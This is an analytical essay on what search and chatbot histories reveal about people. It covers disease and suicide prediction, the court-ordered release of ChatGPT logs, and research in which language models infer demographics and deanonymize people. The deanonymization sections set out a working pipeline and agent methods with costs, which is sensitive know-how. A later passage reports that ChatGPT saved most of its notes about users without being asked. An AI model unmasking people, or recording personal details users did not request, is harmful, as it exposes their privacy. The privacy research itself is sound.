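White and Horvitz searched for "headache" and counted how often the top ten results mentioned each of three causes. Brain tumours accounted for 26% of the mentions, tension for 48% and caffeine withdrawal for 26%. Yet only about 1 American in 10,000 develops a brain tumour each year. Writers understandably give tumours a lot of space, but readers may take the amount of coverage as a measure of the risk. In a survey of 515 Microsoft employees, more than three-quarters had at least once assumed that search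 results listed the likeliest causes first. White and Horvitz also suspected a feedback loop in which worried people click on frightening results and the search engine, treating clicks as a sign of relevance, ranks those results higher.

They then looked at 11,158 search sessions in which someone looked up a common symptom such as headache or fatigue. Their software found that 5.3% escalated to searches for a serious illness or a graver version of the symptom. But when they read 250 of the sessions the software had classed as unchanged, they found many escalations it had missed, which suggests the true share was about a third. They could not tell how many of these people were frightened rather than just curious.

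Nearly a quarter of the employees surveyed at a technology company said that something they read online had pushed them to make a medical appointment. Of those, 73% said the appointment reassured them that their worries were unjustified. The respondents were volunteers from one company, so the percentages may not hold for other people.

Escalation could be a serious problem for the pancreatic cancer classifier. The researchers had excluded from the negative cases everyone who searched for the cancer by name, including healthy people who had started with a stomach ache and frightened themselves. In the companion paper, Paparrizos and colleagues ran the classifier on new data that included 48,221 people who had searched for the cancer without writing as if they had it. It still identified 8.7% of the positive cases at the strictest setting, so it seems to have kept working with frightened searchers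 in the data.

The log may even show what caused a worried search. In *Predicting Escalations of Medical Queries Based on Web Page Structure and Content*, White and Horvitz (2010) tried to predict from a web page whether its readers would go on to search for a more serious condition. Software that screened for disease could give less weight to searches that followed a page likely to prompt them.

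### Whether to warn people

The first argument for a warning is that doctors usually find pancreatic cancer late. According to *Factors Associated with Stage at Diagnosis in Pancreatic Cancer* (2026), 44% of patients live at least five years if doctors find the cancer before it spreads, compared with 3% if it has reached distant organs. No screening is recommended for the general population, and only 10% to 20% of eventual patients would qualify for existing programmes because of family history or known mutations. Many people with cancer also delay seeing a doctor because they think their symptoms don't need one. *Acceptability of Sharing Internet Browsing History for Cancer Research* (2026) attributes about 60% of the time between first symptoms and diagnosis to this mistake, which a message on the screen might correct.

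The benefit of a warning depends on how much earlier it leads doctors to find the tumour. Paparrizos and colleagues estimated that moving a diagnosis from stage III to stage II could raise five-year survival from 3% to between 5% and 7%. For the 64 patients in the first row of the table, that would mean one to three more people alive after five years. If all 64 moved from the worst stage to the best, about 26 more would be alive. Even these estimates may overstate the benefit of early detection, because survival is counted from the day of diagnosis. A patient whose doctors find the tumour five months sooner will seem to live five months longer even if she dies on the same day. Barcroft and colleagues point out that screening for ovarian cancer did not reduce deaths in two large trials.

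But the same setting would also flag 100 healthy people. They would face scans and perhaps an endoscopy, and some might have needless surgery. Being told that they might have one of the deadliest cancers would frighten them far more than a page about headaches would. Paparrizos and colleagues cite an estimate that active screening is worth its cost only if at least 16% of the people screened have the disease or its precursors. Only the strictest setting in the table meets that threshold, and it misses 95% of the cases.

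No one in the log had asked for a medical opinion. Bing's terms of service allowed Microsoft to collect the data to improve its search results, but users hadn't agreed to be screened for cancer, and some people would rather not know whether they have it. The identifier in the pancreatic cancer study belonged to a browser on one machine, so on a shared computer the patient's teenage son might see a warning first.

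The researchers did not warn any users or recommend that Bing do so. They called the results promising, asked for clinical trials, and said a company would first have to resolve problems with false alarms, anxiety, privacy and legal liability. They suggested that people could opt in after learning the error rates, or that the classifier could run privately on a person's own phone. *Population-scale hand tremor analysis via anonymized mouse cursor signals* (2019) also proposes opt-in screening for neurological disorders. This seems right, because the evidence justifies a trial with volunteers but not unrequested warnings based on a diagnosis that no doctor has confirmed.

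Paparrizos and colleagues also raised the possibility of alerting doctors separately from patients. That could spare a healthy person some fear, but if she hadn't agreed to it, her doctor would learn of the suspicion before she did. Another of their suggestions, which requires no prediction, is for a search engine to give a person a summary of her symptom searches to take to an appointment. The dates might help her doctor, and she could cross out any searches she had made for someone else, such as her father.

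## Psychosis and suicide risk in donated search histories

Some psychiatric researchers have asked patients to download their Google histories through a service called Google Takeout and donate them, as researchers did in the London cancer study. The psychiatric researchers compared the searches with hospital records or the dates of past suicide attempts. According to *Promises and Pitfalls of Internet Search Data in Mental Health*, such studies are rarer than those that track searches across whole populations.

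### The month before a first admission

*Utilizing Machine Learning on Internet Search Activity to Support the Diagnostic Process* (Birnbaum, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) compared 42 patients who had schizophrenia or a related disorder with 74 healthy volunteers, all aged 15 to 35. Most of the patients came from a New York clinic for early psychosis. People with psychosis lose touch with reality and may, for example, hear voices. For each patient, the researchers used the four weeks of searches before the first psychiatric admission, when symptoms were probably strong but hospital treatment could not yet have affected the searches. For each volunteer, they used four weeks picked at random.

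The researchers turned each person's searches into 123 features. Of these, 64 described the number and length of searches by hour of the day and in four-day blocks. Another 51 counted words in categories such as anger, health and positive emotion, and the remaining eight were totals, averages and measures of variation.

The best classifier had an AUC of 0.74. It correctly identified 48% of the patients and wrongly flagged 14% of the volunteers. The patients searched less than the volunteers, averaging 193 searches in four weeks compared with 333, and their searches were shorter, especially in the morning. None of the 20 most informative features concerned hearing or perception, so the classifier wasn't simply finding people who had looked up what it means to hear voices.

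Birnbaum and colleagues suggest that the patients were withdrawing from the world or finding it harder to think. That may be right, but they recruited some of the volunteers through a university's online student community. Students search a lot for their coursework, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise students.

A second classifier compared different periods for the same patients: the four weeks before a relapse put them back in hospital and the four weeks after a discharge. The data covered 42 periods before a relapse and 51 after a discharge, from 38 patients. Two versions tied with an AUC of 0.71. One caught 26% of the periods before a relapse and wrongly flagged 8% of the others, while the other caught 53% and wrongly flagged 25%. Before a relapse, patients used more words about hearing, perception and anger, and fewer about health. Birnbaum and colleagues also report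 that patients searched less often before a relapse, but the averages they give are higher for those periods (168 searches) than for the healthier ones (97). A few very heavy searchers may explain the discrepancy.

To test the classifiers, the researchers divided the data into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. Each person contributed only one period to the diagnostic data, so the diagnostic classifier was tested on people who were not in its training data, although they were recruited for the same study. The relapse data often included several periods from the same patient, and Birnbaum and colleagues don't report whether they kept these in the same part. They did not test either classifier on a separate group of patients.

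The study had only 42 patients, so the true share that the diagnostic classifier would recognise could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 63%. The study is decent evidence that searching changes around the onset of psychosis, but it can't give a reliable error rate. *Psychotic relapse prediction via biomarker monitoring*, a systematic review, reports that the relapse classifier has some predictive power, but not strong predictive power. Birnbaum and colleagues conclude that search data alone cannot establish a diagnosis or predict a relapse.

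### Searches before a suicide attempt

In *Perceived Utility and Characterization of Personal Google Search Histories*, Areán, Pratap and colleagues (2021) interviewed 62 people who had attempted suicide and recently been in hospital. Only 26 supplied their searches, nearly 350,000 in all. Of the others, 17 had technical problems, 15 did not want to share and four had no Google account. The searches covered 30 attempts that participants could date to within two weeks.

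Software measured how close each search was in meaning to ten warning signs, such as anger, emptiness, relationship trouble and preparation for an attempt. For instance, it matched "final divorce decree cost" to relationship trouble. The researchers then compared the last 7, 15, 30 and 60 days before each attempt with the same person's usual searching. They counted a measure as changed if it fell within the highest or lowest 1% of that person's normal range.

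Depending on the window, between 15 and 19 of the 30 attempts followed at least one change. Areán and colleagues counted attempts rather than participants, so the number of participants who showed no change is unknown. The most common change, in how much or when the person searched, came before nine attempts. Searches related to suicide methods stood out before seven.

Some of these changes are probably due to chance. The researchers looked at 11 or more measures, each with a 2% chance of counting as changed in an ordinary period. If the measures were independent, about one ordinary period in five would show at least one change. Changes before attempts were more common than that, so the signal is probably real, but the researchers did not build a predictor and test it on new people. Everyone in the study had attempted suicide, so it cannot show how often the same changes occur in other people's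 searches.

Several of the same researchers have since produced the strongest recent study of donated searches. *Applying Anomaly Detection Methods to Google Search Logs* (Ren, Kerbrat and colleagues, 2026) covers 111 suicide attempts by 80 adults. Their software learned what was normal from searches made more than six months before an attempt, then looked for unusual searching in the last 180 days. The researchers tested whether the final 14 days stood out from the rest. The median AUC was 0.75.

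Models trained on one person's searches did better than a general model trained on everyone's. The most useful features differed greatly between people but were consistent across suicide attempts by the same person. The consistency suggests a real pattern, but the differences mean that a model trained on one person may be little use for another. Ren and colleagues tested each model on a later part of the same person's life, which is the right test for software that would monitor someone whose search history it already has. But every 180-day period they tested ended in an attempt, so the result doesn't show how often the software would raise an alarm about someone who has a terrible fortnight and does not attempt suicide.

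Larger samples are hard to get. Comtois, Smythe and colleagues hoped to follow 1,000 people with suicidal thoughts for a year, but from 15,120 sign-up records they ended with 485 participants (*Study Design and Lessons Learned From Using Google Takeout Donations*, 2026). They lost 506 of the 660 people they asked to download their data without help, and they found 489 fraudulent sign-ups. The participants were 30 years old on average. Because 68% were women, Comtois and colleagues warn that models trained on their data may work poorly for men.

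### Depression in ChatGPT histories

The largest study of this kind, *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026), collected ChatGPT histories from 766 people in the United States, Britain and Canada. Each person also completed the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about depression symptoms in the past two weeks, and 195 scored at or above the usual threshold for moderate symptoms.

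Mental health was the topic of 5.7% of the high scorers' ChatGPT conversations, compared with 3.1% for everyone else, and 14.2% of their conversations took place between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7%. They also used words such as "I" and "my" more often. But the two groups overlapped so much that the best classifier had an AUC of only 0.591. It identified 49% of the high scorers, and 34% of the people it flagged were high scorers, compared with 25% if people had been flagged at random.

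Sehgal and colleagues tested the classifier on participants left out of its training, and they had enough of them that chance was less likely to distort the result than in the smaller studies. Their conclusion that the classifier is too weak for screening is convincing. The classifier relied on counts of word categories, though, so a language model that read the conversations might do better. Also, the PHQ-8 measures symptoms and does not provide a diagnosis. Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, plan to compare patients' chatbot logs with their treatment records, according to the university's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*.

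### Ranking patients and flagging the public

A clinic could use even a modestly accurate score to decide whom to call first. Everyone on its list is already a patient and will speak to a clinician, so a mistake in the order may mean only a delay. The AUC measures how well a score ranks people in this way. It is the same whether the condition affects half the group or one person in a million, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if a company flagged members of the public.

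Suppose a classifier for suicide attempts had the error rates of Birnbaum and colleagues' diagnostic classifier, catching 48% of the people who will make an attempt and wrongly flagging 14% of the rest. Among the volunteers whom Comtois and colleagues followed, 81 of 485 attempted suicide within a year. The odds that a flagged volunteer would do so are then

$$\frac{81}{404} \times \frac{0.48}{0.14} \approx 0.69,$$

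which is a probability of 41%. For the general public, Areán and colleagues cite a figure of 1.4 million attempts in the United States in 2017, about four for every 1,000 people. If each attempt was by a different person, the same classifier would flag about 46 million Americans, of whom 1.5% would attempt suicide that year.

Shortening the period makes the task harder still:

| Group | Period | Share who attempt suicide | Chance that a flagged person will |
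|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers with suicidal thoughts | One year | 16.7% | 41% |
| Volunteers with suicidal thoughts | Two weeks | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| US population | One year | 0.43% | 1.5% |
| US population | Two weeks | 0.017% | 0.06% |

The two-week rows are calculated as if attempts were spread evenly over the year and the classifier's error rates stayed the same. Even among people known to have suicidal thoughts, about 29 of every 30 alarms predicting an attempt in the next two weeks would be false.

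The error rates would probably be worse outside the study. Birnbaum and colleagues excluded volunteers with significant psychiatric symptoms, whereas the public includes people who are depressed or bereaved, and people who search less because they have started asking an assistant instead. Birnbaum and colleagues also did not test whether searches can distinguish psychosis from other disorders, as psychiatrists often need to do in a clinic. Searches about suicide are ambiguous. *Modest google trends associations with mental health patient and general population deaths* lists personal crisis, academic research, professional interest and curiosity after news coverage as possible reasons for them.

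Language models can misjudge psychosis risk even when they have full interviews to read. *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* describes a test in which models read transcripts of interviews with 373 people, 78% of whom were at high risk of psychosis. The best model recognised 93% of the high-risk cases but wrongly flagged 42% of the other people. The models erred mainly by treating ordinary experiences as signs of illness. That might be tolerable in a specialist clinic, but most of the public is not at high risk, and at the same error rate the model would wrongly flag 42% of those people.

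About two-thirds of the people Areán and colleagues interviewed thought search data could be useful for preventing suicide, but 58% raised concerns about accuracy. One said, "I wouldn't want the SWAT team to show up at my door". Many preferred to be connected directly to a counsellor, friend or relative. A milder response may do little, however, since only one of the 33 who had seen Google's link to a suicide hotline had acted on it.

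### How quickly a correct inference goes out of date

Schizophrenia persists from day to day, but suicidal feelings can rise and fall within hours. Areán and colleagues describe warning signs, such as heavier drinking, that change over minutes, hours or days. Comtois and colleagues write that researchers are getting better at identifying who is at risk but still do no better than chance at predicting when a person's risk will be greatest.

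This makes it difficult even to train a classifier. Sehgal and colleagues typically had 13 active months of history for each person, but the questionnaire covered only the last two weeks. In that period, 128 of the 766 participants had no conversations, and the rest typically had seven. Using those two weeks alone, the groups still differed in their topics and late-night use, but the difference in words such as "I" was no longer reliable. Older conversations provide plenty of text, but much of it may come from a time when the person felt quite different.

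Birnbaum and colleagues had a similar problem with their labels. They counted the month after patients left hospital as a healthy period, although they acknowledge that patients may still have symptoms at discharge.

Suppose an assistant infers that a user is suicidal, with an 80% chance of being right, and saves a note. Suppose also that half of such crises end each week. The chance that she is still in the same crisis after *t* weeks is

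$$0.8 \times \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{t},$$

which is 5% after four weeks. These numbers are invented, and she could have another crisis, so the assistant shouldn't assume that she is safe. But a note reading "user is suicidal" would look exactly as it did on the first day. A reassuring note can go out of date in the same way. If the assistant saved "feeling much better" when she left hospital, it might take a new crisis less seriously. A note that she said on 3 March that she wanted to die would at least remain true, and its date would show how old the evidence was.

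An assistant could make a fresh judgement each time instead of relying on old conclusions, but to notice that someone has changed this week, it would still need a baseline for that person. The individual models that Ren and colleagues found most accurate learned this baseline from searches more than six months old, so a company using their method would have to keep months of each person's earlier searches.

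## What ChatGPT histories reveal after names are removed

The people in the studies of psychosis and suicide risk chose to donate their histories, but nobody asked the ChatGPT users whose conversations have become evidence in a New York copyright case. The New York Times and other news publishers, which are suing OpenAI over its use of their articles, obtained 20 million conversations to find out how often ChatGPT repeats those articles. OpenAI first used software to remove names and other identifying details. How well this protects the users depends on what the remaining text reveals about them.

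### Twenty million conversations

In May 2024 the publishers asked for chat logs related to their content. OpenAI replied that it kept old conversations in a compressed form it could not search, so the two sides agreed to work from a sample. The publishers proposed 1.4 billion conversations, later asked the court for 120 million, and settled for 20 million. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes the 20 million as a random sample of consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024.

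OpenAI then offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations related to the publishers' articles, but the publishers wanted all of it. The magistrate judge, Ona Wang, sided with the publishers in an *Order* of 7 November 2025. She wrote that OpenAI had not explained why two protections were inadequate: the protective order, which restricts what the parties may do with evidence, and OpenAI's own "exhaustive de-identification" of the logs. She also cited a California case in which a judge had ordered Anthropic to give music publishers an entire sample of five million records.

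OpenAI (2025) took its objections to the district judge, Sidney Stein. The publishers themselves had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations were likely to be relevant, or 200 to 1,200 in this sample. The others came from people with no part in the dispute, who use ChatGPT to draft intimate letters or ask about their immigration status. OpenAI added that Anthropic had volunteered its whole sample, which contained single questions with their answers, while OpenAI's contained complete conversations. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI must turn over 20 million ChatGPT conversations to New York Times*, OpenAI compared the difference to eavesdropping on a whole conversation instead of five seconds of it. This is a good point, as the six questions that suggested a pregnancy show.

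Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that Wang's rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". Under that standard for reviewing a magistrate judge's order, he did not have to decide whether he would have ordered the same thing. The National Law Review (2026) reports that he relied on the reduced size of the sample, the de-identification and the protective order as safeguards, and that he described users as having "voluntarily submitted" their chats to OpenAI. But users may not have known what someone could infer from what they submitted.

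OpenAI has since complied. It had said that the Times's outside lawyers and their technical consultants would be able to see the conversations, and OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing anything not directly relevant. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs that predate its filter against repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the publishers later asked for sanctions against OpenAI, accusing it of deleting chat logs. The main question, whether OpenAI's use of the articles was lawful, is still open. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported on 2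 November that the publishers were waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which could settle it without a trial.

These logs are much better guarded than the ones AOL published in 2006, but the protective order only restricts a small group of lawyers and consultants. De-identification is supposed to make the text itself safe, and researchers can use other people's chats to test whether it does.

### Guessing country, gender and age

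For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They recruited the donors through a crowdworking site and had them supply their age, gender and country. The researchers used Llama 3.3, a language model anyone can download, to find and remove messages in which people described themselves, such as "as a 25 year old woman". Then they gave the same model the remaining messages and asked it to guess each person's country, gender and age bracket, with a short explanation each time.

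They report the results as F1 scores, which combine recall (the share of real cases found) with precision, the share of the model's positive answers that are right. F1 is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that is low if either of them is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The donors included 360 women. The model labeled 237 people as women and was right about 181 of them, giving it a precision of 76%, a recall of 50% and an F1 of 0.61 for women. A program that labeled everyone a woman would have a recall of 100% but a precision of only 34%, for an F1 of 0.51. For men, the model's F1 was 0.84. The weighted F1, which averages the scores for women and men in proportion to the size of each group, was 0.76.

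| Weighted F1 | Always giving the commonest answer | Classifier trained on words and writing style | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The classifier in the middle column learned from other donors whose answers the researchers knew. The language model did better without such training, so someone who obtained a set of logs would need no labelled examples to start guessing.

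The scores look less impressive as plain percentages. The model got the gender of 76% of the donors right, but always answering "man" would have been right for 66%. It got age right 52% of the time, compared with 40% for always answering "25 to 34". It did far better than always giving the most common answer only for country, with 81% right compared with 43% for "India".

The choice of donors also raises the country score. When the model wrongly placed a Pakistani in the United States, the mistake lowered the recall for Pakistan but not the precision for any of the four countries in the study. The F1 for country can therefore be higher than the share of correct answers. If the study had included Americans, those mistakes would also have lowered the precision for the United States.

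Zaman and Garimella stress how little text the model needed. Among people whose country or gender it eventually got right, it typically settled on the answer within the first 5% of their history. Among all donors, it got the country right for 59% and the gender right for 73% when given 5% of each history.

Even 5% of a donor's history may reveal more than the court sample in the Times case does about any one person. The donors wrote over 1,000 messages each on average, so 5% is about 50 messages, whereas the court sample consists of separate conversations chosen at random. A lawyer reading one of those conversations would often have less information than the model did. Zaman and Garimella also tested their own filter, and OpenAI's procedure may remove more or less than theirs.

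### Whether the place names were still there

Guessing that someone lives in Nigeria takes little inference if she has asked about buses from Lagos to Ibadan. Zaman and Garimella write in their introduction that they removed named entities, such as the names of people, places and organisations. But according to their methods section, software tagged the names for a separate count of what people disclosed, and only the filter for self-descriptions removed any messages. The instructions for that filter, printed in an appendix, mention age, gender, family role, religion and background, but not places.

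If the methods section is right, the question about the buses stayed in. Even if the introduction is right, a Brazilian's questions in Portuguese would have kept their place names, because the tagging software worked only on English. Zaman and Garimella point out that the Portuguese would have revealed the country anyway. The result for country therefore shows that removing self-descriptions does not hide where people live, but it is poor evidence that a model can work out someone's country from style and subject matter alone.

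Place names matter much less for gender and age, so those results are a better test. They still depend on how many self-descriptions the filter missed. One of the researchers checked it on 100 messages, but they do not report its error rate. In a history of 1,000 messages, a single overlooked "as a mother" would be enough to reveal the user's gender.

Zaman and Garimella found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages, most often about work and education. This count should also be read with care, because they told the model that classified the messages to assume users were asking about themselves unless they clearly said otherwise. Under that rule, the model would have treated the illnesses Thelma Arnold looked up for her friends as her own.

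### Women read as men and everyone read as young

The model mistook 165 of the 360 women (46%) for men and gave no usable answer for another 14. It mistook only 56 of the 697 men (8%) for women.

The model gave the answer "man" for 89% of the men but also for 46% of the women, so that answer was weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 2. The answer "woman" was about six times as likely for a woman as for a man. Advertisers who treated both answers as equally reliable would make most of their mistakes about women.

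When the model had their whole history, it placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the correct age group. It put older people in younger brackets, and in its explanations it treated their use of modern software as a sign of youth. One person over 45, for example, had discussed a 3D modelling program.

Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations and found four recurring assumptions: that people who ask about technical subjects are men, that people with technical skill are Westerners, that people who write fluent English are American, and that people with contemporary interests are young. These assumptions could lead the model to guess both the country and the gender of a Pakistani woman wrongly if she writes good English and asks about Linux.

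However, a language model's explanation is not always its real reason for an answer. The pattern of errors fits the explanations, but a tendency to answer "man" by default would also produce many more mistakes about women than about men. The researchers did not try changing only the subject of a history, say from Linux to gardening, and asking again, which would help to separate the two possibilities.

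They also overstate one of the errors, writing that the model misidentified about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis as American or British. That would be about 140 people, but according to their appendix, the model placed only 113 donors from all four countries in the United States or Britain. It did get the country wrong for about 140 Nigerians and Pakistanis, but its precision for India implies that it placed about 60 people there who lived elsewhere. The model still clearly leaned towards America and Britain, which made up 91% of the answers that named a country outside the study.

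Such mistakes do not usefully protect people. If the model takes a woman for a man, her gender stays private, but she may see the wrong advertisements or get advice meant for somebody else, and she will probably never know why. Zaman and Garimella acknowledge that the donors were younger, more technical and more fluent in English than most people in their countries. The model might make different mistakes about other people.

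### The same people's Google searches

Of the Indian donors, 212 also supplied their Google and YouTube histories, so Zaman and Garimella could compare what each record revealed about the same person. These are the weighted F1 scores:

| | ChatGPT | Google searches | YouTube searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age bracket | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Gender | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Religion | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
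| Education | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Monthly income | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Vote in 2024 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.43 |

ChatGPT histories were the best source for predicting age, education and voting, and search histories were the best for gender, religion and income. Zaman and Garimella suggest that searches are more concentrated. For example, people look up prayers and religious rituals on YouTube, which reveals their religion more directly than most ChatGPT conversations do.

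The study covered only 212 people, so the smaller differences between the ChatGPT and Google scores mean little. For example, the model recognised 20 of the 38 women from their ChatGPT messages and 23 from their Google searches. The other 174 people were men, so always answering "man" would score 0.74 for gender. The researchers don't report what always guessing the most common answer would score for religion or income, and they give no margins of error for the comparison. The table supports their conclusion that ChatGPT histories are about as revealing as search histories, but it is not enough to rank the two for each trait.

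Stereotypes also misled the model when it used searches. It mistook women who had looked up motorcycles, whiskey or technical certificates for men, and men who had looked up romantic Bollywood songs for women. It often mistook high earners for middle earners because most of their searches were for ordinary things, while students who looked up expensive goods could seem rich. It couldn't identify any of the 18 people aged 45 or over from any of the records.

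### From a description to a name

Attribute inference with language models goes back to *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023), which showed that models could infer location, occupation and income from what people wrote on Reddit. A skilled human investigator could pick up the same clues, but a model does it far more cheaply. In 2026 several researchers went further, from describing a person to finding the person's name.

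Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, divide the work into four stages:

1. A language model reads everything a person has posted and writes a summary of the identifying details, such as jobs, interests and places.
2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries have similar numbers, and finds the candidates closest to the person.
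3. A stronger model compares the best candidates with the person and picks one or none.
4. The software gives each match a confidence score and discards those below a chosen threshold.

The last stage lets an attacker trade recall for precision. An attacker who wants to harass as many people as possible may accept some wrong names, while one who wants to be sure of each name can set a high threshold and give up on most targets.

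So that they could check their matches, the researchers chose users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000. At 99% precision, the full method correctly matched 45.1% of the profiles. Without the third stage, in which a model reasons about the candidates, it matched 4.4%. An older method that compares fixed lists of employers, cities and programming languages matched 0.1%.

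In another test, an AI agent searched the open web using only a description of each person. It correctly named 226 of 338 Hacker News users and got 25 wrong, for a recall of 67% and a precision of 90%. Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

People who link their forum account to their CV are probably careless about anonymity, so recall would be lower for people who are trying to hide. Recall also depends heavily on how much somebody writes. When the researchers matched Reddit users only by the films they had discussed, they identified 3% of those who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more, at 90% precision.

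Lermen and colleagues argue that the high precision should carry over to other people. But precision depends on the base rate, here the share of targets who have a match among the candidates. If π is that share, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + \pi W + (1-\pi) F}$$

*R* is the recall, *W* is the share of people with a match whom the software links to the wrong candidate, and *F* is the share of people without a match whom it links to someone anyway. In the Hacker News tests, π was 1 because every target had a match among the candidates.

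The researchers then varied π, using Reddit histories that they had split into an earlier and a later part. They report that even if only 1 target in 10,000 had a match, the software would still find 9% of the matchable people at 90% precision. To reach that precision, the software could name someone for only about one in a million of the people with no match, and the researchers tested only about 5,000 such people, too few to support the claim. A single false match among them would have lowered the estimated precision to about 4%, so there must have been none at that setting. But even with no false matches in 5,000, the true rate could be as high as about 6 in 10,000, which would make the precision 1.5%. The method clearly works when the target is likely to be among the candidates, but how well it would work in a search through millions of strangers is still unknown.

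### The scientists who talked to Anthropic

The nearest public equivalent of a de-identified chat log is a collection of 1,250 interviews that Anthropic released in December 2025. An AI interviewer had asked people how they used AI at work, and Anthropic had redacted some details. The day after the release, the computer scientist Tianshi Li told the company that the redactions were not enough.

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) focused on the 125 interviews with scientists, which began with a request to describe a recent project. In 24 of them, the scientist mentioned published work. Li had a language model search the web for matching publications, then checked the highest-confidence results by hand. Six interviews matched a specific work. Some of these works were theses, which have only one author and so identify the interviewee. Each attempt took about four minutes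 and cost less than 50 cents. Often no single answer identified the scientist, but the interviewer's follow-up questions drew out a little more information each time.

Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that it had advised them not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redactions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". That fairly describes what redaction can do, but participants may have expected more. The script for the general workforce interviews assured people that what they said "won't be personally attributed to you". By 8 January 2026 Anthropic had clarified the dataset's description and taken no further action.

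Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 of the scientists. Their agent named 11, and they judged nine of the names to be right. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, later searched all 1,250 interviews and considered 43 matches (3.4%) verified. In both studies the researchers judged the matches themselves, because nobody outside Anthropic has a list of participants. The scientists were also unusually easy to find, since they had published detailed accounts of the work they were describing. If a nurse or a plumber said just as much about a working day, there might be no public record to match it with.

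### What is left when the names are masked

To get around the missing answers, Wen and Li had a language model write an artificial interview for each of 822 real people, using public facts. These people had identified themselves on a Reddit forum where people answer questions about their lives. Human judges could not tell the artificial interviews from real ones. Of the 15 combinations of model and settings, the best five each identified between 47% and 48% of the people. Three of the models could identify between 15% and 28% without searching the web, apparently because they had learned enough about these people in training.

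Wen and Li then tried to protect the interviews. For this they used 143 transcripts that at least one model had already solved, so the percentages describe people who were findable to begin with. These are the average shares that 12 set-ups still identified:

| Protection | Average share identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Masking names of people, places and organisations | 62.0% |
| Masking names and paraphrasing | 45.9% |
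| Deleting passages that a model had learned to recognise as identifying | 35.1% |
| Replacing identifying facts with false ones | 34.2% |
| Telling the attacking model to respect privacy | 21.6% |

Masking names gave little protection. At least one of the set-ups still succeeded on 85.3% of the transcripts, because a job, a project and a span of years can be enough to identify somebody. For example, "I ran the only otter hospital in the county until the flood" contains no name to mask. Putting false facts in the transcripts worked better, but some of the models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. A log full of false facts would also be useless to courts and to many researchers.

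The instruction to respect privacy had the largest effect on average, but it is the least dependable protection because an attacker can leave it out. When the models followed the instruction and withheld the name, the name had already appeared in their search results 37% of the time. More than half of these answers also described the person in detail.

Wrong names are a danger too. When the right name appeared in the search results but the model still settled on someone else, 82% of the time it named a specific person who had nothing to do with the interview. For six of the set-ups, keeping only the answers that the model marked as confident raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%. A careful attacker would filter answers this way, but a curious employer with one transcript and a chatbot might not.

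Most of the 20 million conversations in the Times case probably reveal far less about the users than these interviews do. But if one conversation in 10,000 contained enough to identify the user, perhaps because it included a draft of a job application, that would be 2,000 conversations. The risk would be small while a few lawyers read them under supervision on a secure system. If the logs leaked, the protective order could not undo the leak, and de-identification would be the users' only protection.

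## What ChatGPT saved about its users

The guesses about age, gender and country in the studies of donated histories came from the researchers' own models. ChatGPT also writes its own notes about its users. Until recently, the data users could download from OpenAI included those notes and the conversations that led to them, so researchers could compare what people said with what ChatGPT saved.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT had saved about 80 users, nearly all of them in Europe or the United States. Each had used ChatGPT for at least 90 days and had at least 100 conversations. The participants obtained their data under the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, and donated it to the study.

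ChatGPT updates its memory through a separate program called "bio". When bio finishes an update, the log shows the line "model set context updated". Because the log links each message to the one before it, the researchers could trace back from that line to the note ChatGPT had sent to bio, and then to the user message that had prompted it. They found 2,050 notes from 65 of the 80 people. In the conversations that produced notes, about one in eleven user messages led to one.

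This method finds a note only if the conversation is still in the log. People probably delete the chats that embarrass them most, so the most sensitive notes may be the most likely to be missing.

### Notes that people had not asked for

Dash and colleagues report that ChatGPT saved 96% of the notes without a direct request. They searched the messages that prompted the notes for terms such as "remember", "note that", "save" and "forget", and counted 84 requests.

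A word list can miss requests to remember something and wrongly flag other messages as requests. "From now on, call me Sam" is a request to remember something but contains none of those words, while "save" and "store" appear in questions about files and shops. The terms the paper mentions are also all English, although 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages.

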